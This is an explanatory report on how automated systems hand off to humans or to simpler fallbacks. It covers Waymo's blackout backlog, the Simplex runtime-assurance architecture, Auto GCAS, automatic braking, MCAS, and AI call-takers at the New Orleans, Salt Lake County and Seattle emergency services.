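*Utilisation* is the share of the agents' time that requests take up. At 100 requests a minute, 70 agents spending 30 seconds on each have a utilisation of 71%. A backlog can shrink only in the time left over, so waits grow steeply as utilisation approaches 100%. For one agent, with requests arriving at random and varying widely in length, the average wait is the average handling time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is utilisation. The table applies this formula, and its equivalent for a larger team, to 30-second requests:

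| Utilisation | Average wait with one agent | Average wait with a pool of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 minutes | Well under a second |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | About 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | About 5 seconds |
| 99% | About 50 minutes | About 40 seconds |
| Over 100% | Grows for as long as the surge lasts | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

A large pool of agents copes much better than a single agent, but it gives less warning. At 95% utilisation, its average wait is still only five seconds, so a manager who watches only reply times may see nothing wrong until the spare capacity has almost gone. If requests double at that point, the pool falls behind by about 126 requests a minute, and within ten minutes a new request faces a wait of about nine minutes. The blackout fits this pattern, with hours of apparently normal service before a sudden backlog. Outsiders can't confirm this,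 because all seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suspects that the self-driving industry lacks good systems for assessing, triaging, queuing and reassigning requests when more arrive than agents can handle. He warns that this could create spiralling delays, worse than the shortage of agents alone would cause.

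Images from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which illustrates how this could happen. If five of them are lined up at a dark intersection, an agent who answers the fifth car first frees none of them. By the time that car reaches the front, the answer may be out of date and the car will need a new one. Smith points out that software that treats each car as independent may have trouble freeing the right one first. He was speculating, and he also considered whether wireless links had failed or the cars had rejected the agents' advice. Waymo later confirmed a backlog, but not that its handling of the queue had made it worse.

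### Letting the cars decide

Waymo's main response was to reduce how often its cars request confirmation from people. The company said it had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It now sends the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Its filing to the regulator describes a system for marking an area as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests.

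This is a move toward automation, since the machine now keeps cases that it used to pass to a person. The cost rule could justify this in two ways. The first is that p, the machine's chance of error, has fallen. When a car detects no light at an intersection, the power may be off, or the lamp facing the car may have failed while drivers on the cross street still have a green light. If the car also has data showing that the whole neighbourhood has lost power, a dark signal is much less ambiguous.

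The other justification is that D, the harm from waiting, has risen because the queue is long. That can also be a good reason for a car to proceed, but it doesn't make the car's assessment of the intersection more accurate, so the two justifications need different evidence. Waymo could support the first by showing that its cars make fewer mistakes when they have information about the outage. To support the second, it would have to compare the harm from the remaining mistakes with the harm that waiting cars do to everyone else.

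A blackout also makes human help more useful in some situations. According to Waymo, police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections that day. A car that treats every dark signal in a marked area as a four-way stop will be wrong wherever an officer is waving the cross traffic through. A careful version of the update would let the car handle dark signals without asking a person, but still have it ask when an officer is directing traffic.

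The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but agents had confirmed an unknown number of them, so they don't show how the cars perform without that check. Even if the cars had made every crossing unaided and without an accident, the true accident rate could plausibly be as high as one in 2,300 crossings. At that rate, another blackout of the same size would lead to about three accidents.

The change still seems reasonable for the narrow question of whether a signal has lost power. Waymo told Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, which suggests that many are precautionary. The checks also caused harm by leaving cars stopped in the road. But no later blackout on this scale appears to have tested the new behaviour, so the evidence for it comes largely from Waymo.

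### Other ways to handle a surge

Hiring more staff would be the most direct remedy, but it would be expensive. To answer 1,000 simultaneous requests within a minute, the team in the illustration would need 500 agents, about seven times its normal size, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Keeping extra staff on call would cost less. In San Francisco, nearly four hours passed between the start of the main outage and the surge in requests, which might have been long enough to bring people in. On-call staff would need training beforehand, because Waymo's agents have to pass a certification test for each type of request.

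According to KQED, Waymo told the hearing it could add agents to match demand but did not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, called the company's support "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

A priority queue costs much less. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 waiting cars are blocking ambulances, fire engines or buses. Seventy agents could take all 50 requests at once and finish in 30 seconds, while the other cars would wait only about 20 seconds longer. This would nearly eliminate the most harmful delays without adding capacity. The gain shrinks if a large share of the cars are blocking someone.

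The difficulty is knowing which cars to help first. The city had some of that information that night. At 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., it sent companies messages telling them to avoid the area around the Grant Avenue fire, but at 5:53 a dispatcher trying to get a Waymo car removed was still on hold. The city's fire and emergency management departments have since recommended connecting such messages directly to Waymo's software. Waymo's representative would not commit to that at the hearing, although SFCTA reports that the company has been creating a triage system for operational problems.

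Operators can also use one answer for many cars. If 20 cars send requests about whether the lights at the same intersection are working, an agent needs to check only once, and the software can pass the answer to every car that arrives in the next few minutes. Waymo's blackout marker applies this idea to a whole area. Sharing answers works for facts that stay true for a while, but whether the road is clear at this moment must be checked separately for each car.

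An agent who wrongly confirms one crossing endangers the people around one car, but a wrong entry on a shared map can mislead every car in the area. Because one entry replaces hundreds of separate replies, the operator can spare a second person to check it.

Withdrawing the fleet early prevents the requests, but Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after the surge began. The city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Ending new trips does not clear the streets, because cars may still have to cross dark intersections to reach a depot. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. An alert triggered by the power cut itself would come earlier, because in December the requests did not surge until hours after the lights went out.

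Storms are easier to prepare for because forecasters can predict them. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in an incident registry, records that Waymo said it had tracked a storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m. One of its cars still blocked a flooded intersection, and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026) reports that four days later, San Francisco's mayor announced that the company had agreed to pause before the next storm arrived. Pausing early leaves people without rides, which will matter more if a city comes to depend on robotaxis in emergencies.

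The last remedy is to change what cars do by default when replies are slow. A Waymo car that loses its connection to remote staff is supposed to pull over, but during the blackout some cars waiting for a reply stayed in the intersection. A car stopped there can block an ambulance even if its connection is working.

A time limit would remove that difference. If no reply came within, say, 60 seconds, the car would act as though the connection had failed, much as Aurora's trucks are supposed to. Smith would go further by setting a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. On the industry's scale of driving automation, a level 4 system must reach that condition without a person's help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

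If the time limit starts only once the car is in the intersection, the car is still in the way for a minute. The software could instead check the current wait for a reply before the car gets there. If replies were taking seven minutes, the car could pull over a block earlier or turn off the dark street, and wait where other traffic could pass.

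## Automated fallbacks that act without a person

A parked robotaxi can wait seven minutes for a reply, but a car two seconds from hitting the back of a lorry can't wait for its driver, because drivers in the takeover experiments needed about 2.7 seconds on average to start braking or steering. More time doesn't help if the person has fainted or the radio link has failed. The person's chance of error, q in the cost rule, is then close to 1, so deferring to them achieves nothing.

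An automated fallback is a simpler action that takes over automatically when the main system, which may be a person or a computer, can no longer be trusted. The fallback has to be more dependable than what it replaces, and engineers usually achieve that by having it do much less.

### A complex controller with a simple one behind it

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a sorting problem. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is provably correct. The fast program runs first, with a time limit. A wrapper lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and a short check then confirms the order in one pass. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The final answer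 is always correct, even if the fast program has bugs.

A moving vehicle is harder, because nobody may be able to say whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead. This arrangement, the Simplex architecture, is one form of what engineers call *runtime assurance*. It repeats four steps many times a second:

1. A complex controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes a command.
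2. A monitor predicts the state the vehicle would be in after that command.
3. If a simpler, trusted controller could still recover from that state, the switch lets the command through.
4. If not, the switch gives control to the simple controller, which brings the vehicle to safety.

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a complex controller without having to prove it safe. Commercial aviation's benchmark for an "extremely improbable" failure is one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so testing alone cannot show that a neural network meets the benchmark. Engineers instead verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, and don't have to repeat that work each time they update the complex one.

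Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which by then had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits where the secondary controller could take over and keep it stable.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

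The architecture is sound only if the monitor switches while the simple controller can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes *admissible* states, which break no safety limit, from *recoverable* states, where the simple controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

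If a car's simple controller can only brake, the stopping distance determines which states are recoverable. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, the car stops in 25 metres.

A monitor that waits until exactly 25 metres remain will switch too late, because the car keeps moving between checks. Suppose the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the complex controller is accelerating at 3 metres per second squared. By the next check, the car may have covered another 2 metres and sped up enough to need 25.8 metres to stop. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels about 4 more metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor has to switch with about 32 metres left.

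The margin depends on what the engineers assumed about the vehicle. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 50 metres. A monitor that still switches at 32 metres would let the car hit the obstacle at about 48 kilometres per hour. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha write in *RSimplex* that the Simplex architecture copes well with software failures, but that a physical failure can change how the system moves and so invalidate the original design.

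For more complicated machines, engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance, or the monitor can simulate the recovery from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. The advance calculation tends to be overcautious and may be impractical for a complicated system. Simulation works better for complicated systems, but its predictions are less accurate further into the future.

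*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee also requires both the monitor and the simple controller to run in every control cycle, so a crash in the underlying operating system can remove the protection. Sha's group proposed putting the simple controller on its own chip for this reason.

The system also needs a rule for when to return control to the complex controller. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, the complex controller may cause the same danger again, and control can switch repeatedly between the two. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the simple controller keeps control for a minimum time so that the system is stable before the switch back. Other designs require a person to assess the problem and reset the system first.

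Some newer systems blend the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on a modified F-16 in fourteen scenarios over five flights. As the aircraft approached a limit on altitude, g-force or permitted area, the system gradually gave more weight to a backup manoeuvre. It kept the aircraft within all the limits, even when the pilot tried to break them. The system supervised only a human pilot in these tests, so it has not been tested in flight with an AI pilot's commands.

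### Pulling up for an unconscious pilot

In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. As Hobbs and colleagues describe, the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

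In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the complex controller. The system continually predicts the path of its one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to level and a 5 g pull, and compares it with a terrain map. It flies the manoeuvre when the predicted path, plus a safety buffer, would touch the ground.

Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* credits the collision-avoidance system, which the company helped to develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The page is several years old, so the total may now be higher. We can't be certain what would have happened on those flights without the system, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed. Popular Science reports that in two other rescues, over Nevada, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete it. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, the type of crash that the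 system is designed to prevent accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which also helped to develop the system, says in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of these crashes.

The design's first priority was to do no harm, its second was not to interfere with the pilot, and its third was to prevent collisions. During development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, so it would no longer save anyone.

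In 1995, researchers studied how late the system should act by having pilots dive toward the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before recovery would become impossible. An alert pilot would normally have acted by then, so an intervention after that point rarely overrules a pilot who is in control.

Pilots can interrupt Auto GCAS's manoeuvre, reduce its safety buffers for low flying or switch it off. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and whenever a subsystem it relies on has failed. After such a failure the pilot stays in control, so an unconscious pilot is unprotected. The designers accepted this because, with faulty navigation data, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

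### Braking when the driver has not

Automatic emergency braking does a similar job in ordinary cars. Much of the best evidence comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government. It studied 7.7 million vehicles in police-reported crashes in 16 states.

The researchers did not know how far each car had been driven, so they used crashes that braking systems cannot affect as a measure of exposure. If cars without the system ran into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 of these control crashes, and cars with it did so 51 times, the reduction would be 49%. After adjusting for factors such as driver age, weather and speed limit, they found:

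| Type of crash | Reduction with automatic braking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| The same, with moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| The same, with fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, with any injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |

The smaller effect on the worst crashes may be partly due to speed. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so a car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second but 100 metres from 40. At the higher speed, its sensors must detect the obstacle from that much farther away.

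These figures don't isolate the effect of automatic braking. Every car in the study with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so some of the reduction must come from drivers who heard the alarm and braked. But the researchers could not tell whether drivers had switched the system off, and counting those who had would make it look less effective than it is when on. The results for crashes in which cars drifted off the road weakly suggest that automatic action helps more than warnings alone. Lane-departure warnings alone brought no significant reduction, while warnings plus automatic steering corrections cut these crashes by 5.3%. But the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

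IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that nearly all new light vehicles in the United States now have automatic braking. IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, helped broker the voluntary pledge that led to this. The pledge's requirements are modest. A system can qualify by, for example, slowing the car by 5 miles per hour in tests at 12 and 25 miles per hour, though many current systems do far better.

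A federal rule would require much more of automatic emergency braking, including avoiding collisions with other vehicles at up to 62 miles per hour and detecting pedestrians in the dark. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the rule for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models still had trouble at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

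### How MCAS differed

Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

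On 29 October 2018, the sensor feeding MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew fought to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

MCAS and Auto GCAS could both move an aircraft without asking the pilot, but their designs differed in almost every other respect that mattered:

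| | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first built |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty input | Checks for failures and does not act if it finds one | Acted on one sensor without comparing it with the other |
| Repetition | Stops once the aircraft will clear the ground | Could act again five seconds after the pilot corrected it |
| Needless activation | Usually leaves the aircraft climbing with its wings level | Pushed the nose toward the ground |
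| Pilot's override | The pilot can interrupt it or switch it off | Pulling back on the control column did not stop it, though switches could |
| Pilot's knowledge | Pilots train with it, and a display shows when it acts | The flight manuals did not describe it |

Crews could override MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail, but an override helps only if people know about it and can still fly the aircraft after using it. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had the same fault, cut the power and landed safely. Boeing publicised the procedure after the first crash, and the Ethiopian crew also cut the power. But they could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

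The usual conditions for runtime assurance would not have ruled out MCAS's design. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) lists three claims that engineers must support when a monitor can switch from an AI to an older controller. The monitor must switch before the system becomes unsafe, the older controller must be able to keep it safe, and neither the AI nor the monitor may cause that controller to fail. All three claims concern situations where the fallback is needed. MCAS acted promptly when it was not needed, so designers also have to consider what the fallback does after a false alarm.

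Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS inactive if they disagree. With only two sensors, the software can't determine which one is wrong, so it leaves the crew to fly without MCAS. MCAS also activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These changes moved MCAS much closer to the rules Auto GCAS already followed.

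### A stopped car may not be safe

A fallback also needs a safe state to end in. Hobbs and colleagues note that an aircraft can circle, a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit, and a ground vehicle can come to rest in a safe location. For automated cars, this state is called the minimal risk condition. SAE International defines it in J3016, the vehicle engineering standard that also sets out the levels of driving automation.

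The 2021 edition of J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle, to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The 2018 edition used only the words "a condition" and did not require the vehicle to stop. Neither edition requires the vehicle to leave the road. A note in the standard allows it to stop in its current path, pull out of the traffic lane or return to its depot, depending on what has gone wrong.

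Smith has argued for four years that a minimum standard should close this gap. A car that stops in a live lane, as some did in the San Francisco blackout, can no longer drive into anything, but other vehicles may hit it or be unable to get past.

Smith also warned after the blackout that the term might soon become "mitigated risk condition", a change he called unfortunate. Nearly any stop mitigates some risk, so the new name would set an even weaker expectation.

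The main difficulty with a floor is that a live lane is sometimes the best place to stop. A car whose steering has failed may have no safe way to reach the kerb, and a tunnel may have no hard shoulder. A rule that cars must always leave the lane could force a damaged one into a more dangerous manoeuvre. Smith's comparison with what a human driver would do could serve as the floor. A competent driver with failed steering would also stop in the lane, but one who was unsure about a dark traffic light would not wait in the intersection for advice.

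### When the link to the operator fails

Stopping is less attractive when much else depends on the system. Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, consider a port where software schedules ships and cranes under remote human supervision. If the connection fails and the software pauses, ships queue and waste fuel. If the software keeps to its timetable, it may not adjust for worsening weather or a ship with an emergency. Jacobsen and colleagues propose research into an AI that would take over until the supervisors return, changing the docking order and rerouting ships.

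The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no trial, so it is still unknown whether such an AI would do better than a pause. Losing the connection removes the person who might have noticed a mistake, without improving the AI's judgement. Jacobsen and colleagues also list cyberattacks among the causes of lost contact, and an attacker who finds the AI easier to fool than the staff could start by cutting the link.

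An operator can limit these risks by deciding beforehand what the AI may do alone. Following Saltzer and Schroeder, the operator should list the permitted actions and exclude everything else. A port might let the AI delay a ship or hold it at anchor, both of which people can reverse, but not let the AI move dangerous cargo.

When a person returns, the AI needs to hand over to them. Jacobsen and colleagues want the AI to keep a log of its actions that people can review and correct, and to flag decisions it made with incomplete data. In their example, the AI reroutes a ship without current weather reports and marks that decision for a person to confirm. A useful summary would also list the most urgent decisions first. If a tug will leave in ten minutes on the AI's orders, the supervisor needs to know that before reading about a ship that docked an hour ago.

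The AI should keep control when the connection first returns. Jacobsen and colleagues want the change of control to be gradual, which would give the supervisor time to catch up, as Bainbridge's plant operators did before their shifts. The AI could keep to its list of permitted actions until the supervisor has read the summary and explicitly taken over.

### Can a learned model be the trusted part?

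An AI that runs a port during an outage is the fallback, which reverses the usual arrangement. Winther and Fredriksen argue for keeping AI out of safety functions where possible. Safety-critical AI needs as much assurance as any other safety-critical software, and testing alone cannot provide it. If a separate, conventional safety function protects people, a faulty AI only triggers that function too often. This is a reliability problem, which is much easier to tolerate than a safety problem.

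They suggest that a car could avoid collisions using radar or lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) and simple rules. That is plausible for a stationary lorry, but less so for a pedestrian in the dark, whom the car has to distinguish from everything else at the roadside. Simple sensors also make mistakes, and Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, mention radar reflections from manhole covers. Their main example of a safety function that relies on machine learning to perceive the road is emergency braking. The braking itself may be simple and thoroughly tested, but the decision to brake still depends on how accurately the learned model perceives the road ahead.

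A fallback can use a learned model without trusting it. Suppose a car always stores a stopping plan that a checker has already verified. At each step, a neural network proposes the car's next move and a new plan for stopping afterwards. If the checker can verify both in time, the car makes the move and stores the new plan. Otherwise, it carries out the old plan. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes existing designs of this type, which check sequences of commands while the system is running and use a stored safe plan if the check takes too long. The checker serves as the trusted part, as the short check did in Sha's sorting example.

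The method requires the checker to calculate the consequences of an action. Physics gives stopping distances and flight paths, but no comparable formula gives the effect of advice on a frightened caller. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose extending safety filters to conversation. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. If the chatbot says to take a bowl, the child might put a metal one in the microwave, so the filter should change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. They stress that the system needs a safe action to take as well as a way to detect danger.

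To do this, the filter has to predict what the child will do next, and Bajcsy and Fisac would use generative AI to make that prediction. The filter would then also contain a learned model, which might have some of the same blind spots as the chatbot it checks. For conversational services, the more dependable fallback is still a person or a fixed rule that engineers can test in full.

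## How emergency call lines and health services set the direction

Emergency lines and health services combine human fallbacks and fixed rules in different ways. When staff at the New Orleans 911 service are busy, software answers some calls, and a fixed rule then sends many of those callers to the same staff. A call can therefore fail to automation and then fail to human within a few seconds.

### The crash tool in New Orleans

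The AI tool at New Orleans' 911 service handles only repeat reports of car crashes, not non-urgent calls in general. Karl Fasold, the service's director, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each crash brings in 20 or more calls. In August 2026, the Shreveport Times reported that AI would answer the city's 911 calls instead of a human. National outlets ran similar stories before the newspaper corrected its own, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

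Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a notice from the agency that runs the service, describes the steps:

1. Someone reports a crash, and the service notifies responders.
2. While every call-taker is busy, another call comes in from within 200 metres of that crash.
3. The AI answers as New Orleans 911 and asks whether the caller is reporting the accident at that location.
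4. If the caller gives any answer except "yes", in any language, the call returns to the 911 queue for a human.
5. If the caller says "yes", the AI explains that 911 knows about the crash. Callers who were involved or have more information should stay on the line, and the others may hang up.

The machine takes the call at step 2 because the staff are busy, before the caller has said what they want. After that, the default is a person, as Fasold emphasises in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*. The rule follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice by specifying the only answer that lets the machine keep a call.

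Fox News reports that the AI cannot end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is. If it cannot understand a caller, it returns the call to the queue or a human operator. This rule overrides the one for busy periods, so a caller whose strong accent the AI cannot understand is still returned to the queue or an operator during a surge.

The weak point is that a caller can answer "yes" by mistake. A driver who sees a second collision 100 metres from the first, for example, may well say yes when asked about "the accident" on that street, and then hang up. Fasold told Audacy that such a call doesn't count as abandoned, so staff don't have to ring back. A caller who hangs up while waiting for a human, though, stays on the callback list. The service records both calls, but staff have no particular reason to listen to a call that seemed to end well.

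The tool faced a real emergency on New Year's Day 2025, when a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street. Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* reports that an AI agent answered the first two 911 calls and then routed them to a human. The service classified the attack as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds.

The transfer worked and the delay was short, but the episode does not seem to fit the published steps. These were the first calls about the attack, and the tool is supposed to start only near a crash that 911 already knows about. Perhaps there was an earlier crash nearby, or somebody had already entered the attack as one. Otherwise, the tool was working under looser conditions than the agency now describes. According to the same article, callers near a crash go "immediately" to the AI. The article does not mention that staff must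 be busy, a condition the agency includes in its own accounts.

The performance figures come from the agency and its supplier. The agency told Fox News that it reviewed every call the tool handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*, a case study by the supplier, Carbyne, reports more than 3,500 events in 90 days. If the review covered about that many calls, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,200. A reviewer who hears a caller say "yes" also may not be able to tell which accident the caller was looking at.

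### A transfer to someone who is busy

The AI answers only when no call-taker is free, so a caller it sends back to a person joins a queue.

The minutes of Orleans Parish Communication District's *Regular Board Meeting* (2025) show that staff were answering 85% to 90% of calls within 15 seconds, against a national goal of 90%. This figure includes calls that arrived when someone was free, so it doesn't show how long people wait when everyone is busy. If 20% of calls arrived when everyone was busy, and staff answered all the others within 15 seconds, the 10% to 15% of calls that took longer would all come from that 20%. Between half and three-quarters of the people who called at a busy moment would then wait longer than 15 seconds.

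Callers lose no time by talking to the AI if they keep their original place in the queue instead of going to the back. The agency could also move callers forward when they say "no", because they are probably reporting something new, which makes their calls more valuable than another report of the same crash.

The tool should be compared, though, with the same queue without it. Alex Dizengof, Carbyne's chief technology officer, told Government Technology that "the queue is blind", so someone reporting a heart attack waits behind everyone reporting the crash. Carbyne expects its tool to deal with six of every 20 crash calls, saving up to 16 minutes of staff time. Fasold puts the saving at two hours a day or more. These are rough figures from interested parties, but the mechanism is sound. When the tool deals with some of the calls, a caller who says "no" will usually reach a human sooner.

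Callers who reach a human may still have to wait for an interpreter and then for help to arrive. On 14 August 2025, a Spanish-speaking woman called New Orleans 911 because her son, who has special needs, was missing. According to the board minutes, the interpreter dropped off the line during her answer, so the call-taker had to find another and repeat the question. The woman had last seen her son at 3 a.m., and the dispatch rules gave a lower priority to anything more than 30 minutes old. She called back 50 minutes after her first call with new information that raised the priority, but no police unit was free. Officers set out at 3 p.m., nearly five hours after she first called.

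A person took the call and the crash tool played no part, but a fixed rule and a shortage of police still determined how long the family waited. The delay D in the cost rule therefore has to include everything that happens after the transfer.

### Non-emergency lines

Fasold is much more willing to use AI on 311, the city's line for information and routine requests, than on 911. If the AI fails on 311, he told Axios, "it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience", whereas on 911 "someone could die". In the cost rule, L is small for 311 and very large for 911. The planned 311 agent will only give information, which is all that about half of 311 callers want. It won't be able to open repair or collection requests.

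Other call centres have made the same division. In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call-taker named AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). The centre adopted AVA during a severe staff shortage. The call count doesn't measure how many callers needed a person or how many of them reached one.

KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* gives more detail about a larger service, which planned to launch its agent on 4 December 2026. The centre receives about 850,000 calls a year, about 600,000 of them non-emergency. Officials say 70% of those are routine questions, such as how to file a police report. The agent can answer in 30 languages and send information by text or email. If a caller describes any kind of emergency, it should connect them to a live dispatcher. Ivan Whitaker,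 the centre's director, describes it as "very sensitive" to emergencies.

Salt Lake County reverses the New Orleans arrangement. In New Orleans, everything except "yes" goes to a person, so the AI doesn't have to recognise an emergency, but that person is busy. The Salt Lake County AI keeps a call unless it recognises something urgent in it, even though nothing about the trigger implies that the dispatchers are busy. This is the kind of default that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

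L can be low for the whole line but very high for one call. Callers decide for themselves whether to use the non-emergency number, and some choose wrongly. A man whose arm has felt heavy since breakfast might call to ask when the clinic opens, and the agent might text him the opening hours. If one in a thousand non-emergency calls involved a possible emergency like this, Salt Lake County would get 600 of them a year.

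Making the AI more sensitive catches more of these calls but also causes more false alarms. If it wrongly treated 5% of the 600,000 calls as urgent, 30,000 routine calls a year would go to the dispatchers who answer the other 250,000. That may be worthwhile, since a dispatcher can deal with a question about opening hours quickly. But the centre would need to staff its emergency desks for the extra calls, or the transfers would delay people who had dialled 911.

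### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

Seattle's Fire Department uses AI on emergency calls, but the software only advises the dispatcher and never speaks to the caller. The program, from the Danish company Corti, listens to every medical 911 call. When it detects a call that seems suited to a nurse line, it shows a message on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher can then transfer the caller or ignore the message.

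American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line from Texas. Its nurses can give advice, arrange virtual care, send a car to take the patient to a clinic, or order an ambulance. The line is meant to keep ambulances free for the people who need them most.

In *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, an investigation for The Seattle Times, Beekman (2026) reports that the live prompts began in December 2023. The Seattle Fire Department confirmed that it had not told callers about them or held a public review. Its *2023 Annual Report* did mention the launch of "an AI component to our dispatch system", but few callers would have learned about it that way.

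The department also says that dispatchers make the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%, not the 50% that the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, had announced in a Corti news release. As of May 2026, the department had no figures to share on whether callers fared better or worse.

The city also doesn't track what happens after a transfer. When it started using the nurse line in 2022, the department exempted ambulances ordered by nurses from its usual time standards and stopped tracking them. At a council committee meeting in September 2026, the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, stressed that dispatchers make the decision but acknowledged the gap in tracking, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* quotes him as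 saying such calls were "up to AMR to track". Some other cities with nurse lines track the waits for these ambulances and set time limits for them.

It is unknown whether the AI has harmed anyone. The best-known case on the nurse line shows how badly a transfer can end. Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance despite calling 911 back several times. Her estate alleged in a lawsuit that she died without receiving care. AMR settled the lawsuit confidentially in the summer of 2026, according to EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026), but a settlement does not establish fault. Hogan's wait was in 2022, before the live prompts existed, so they cannot have caused it.

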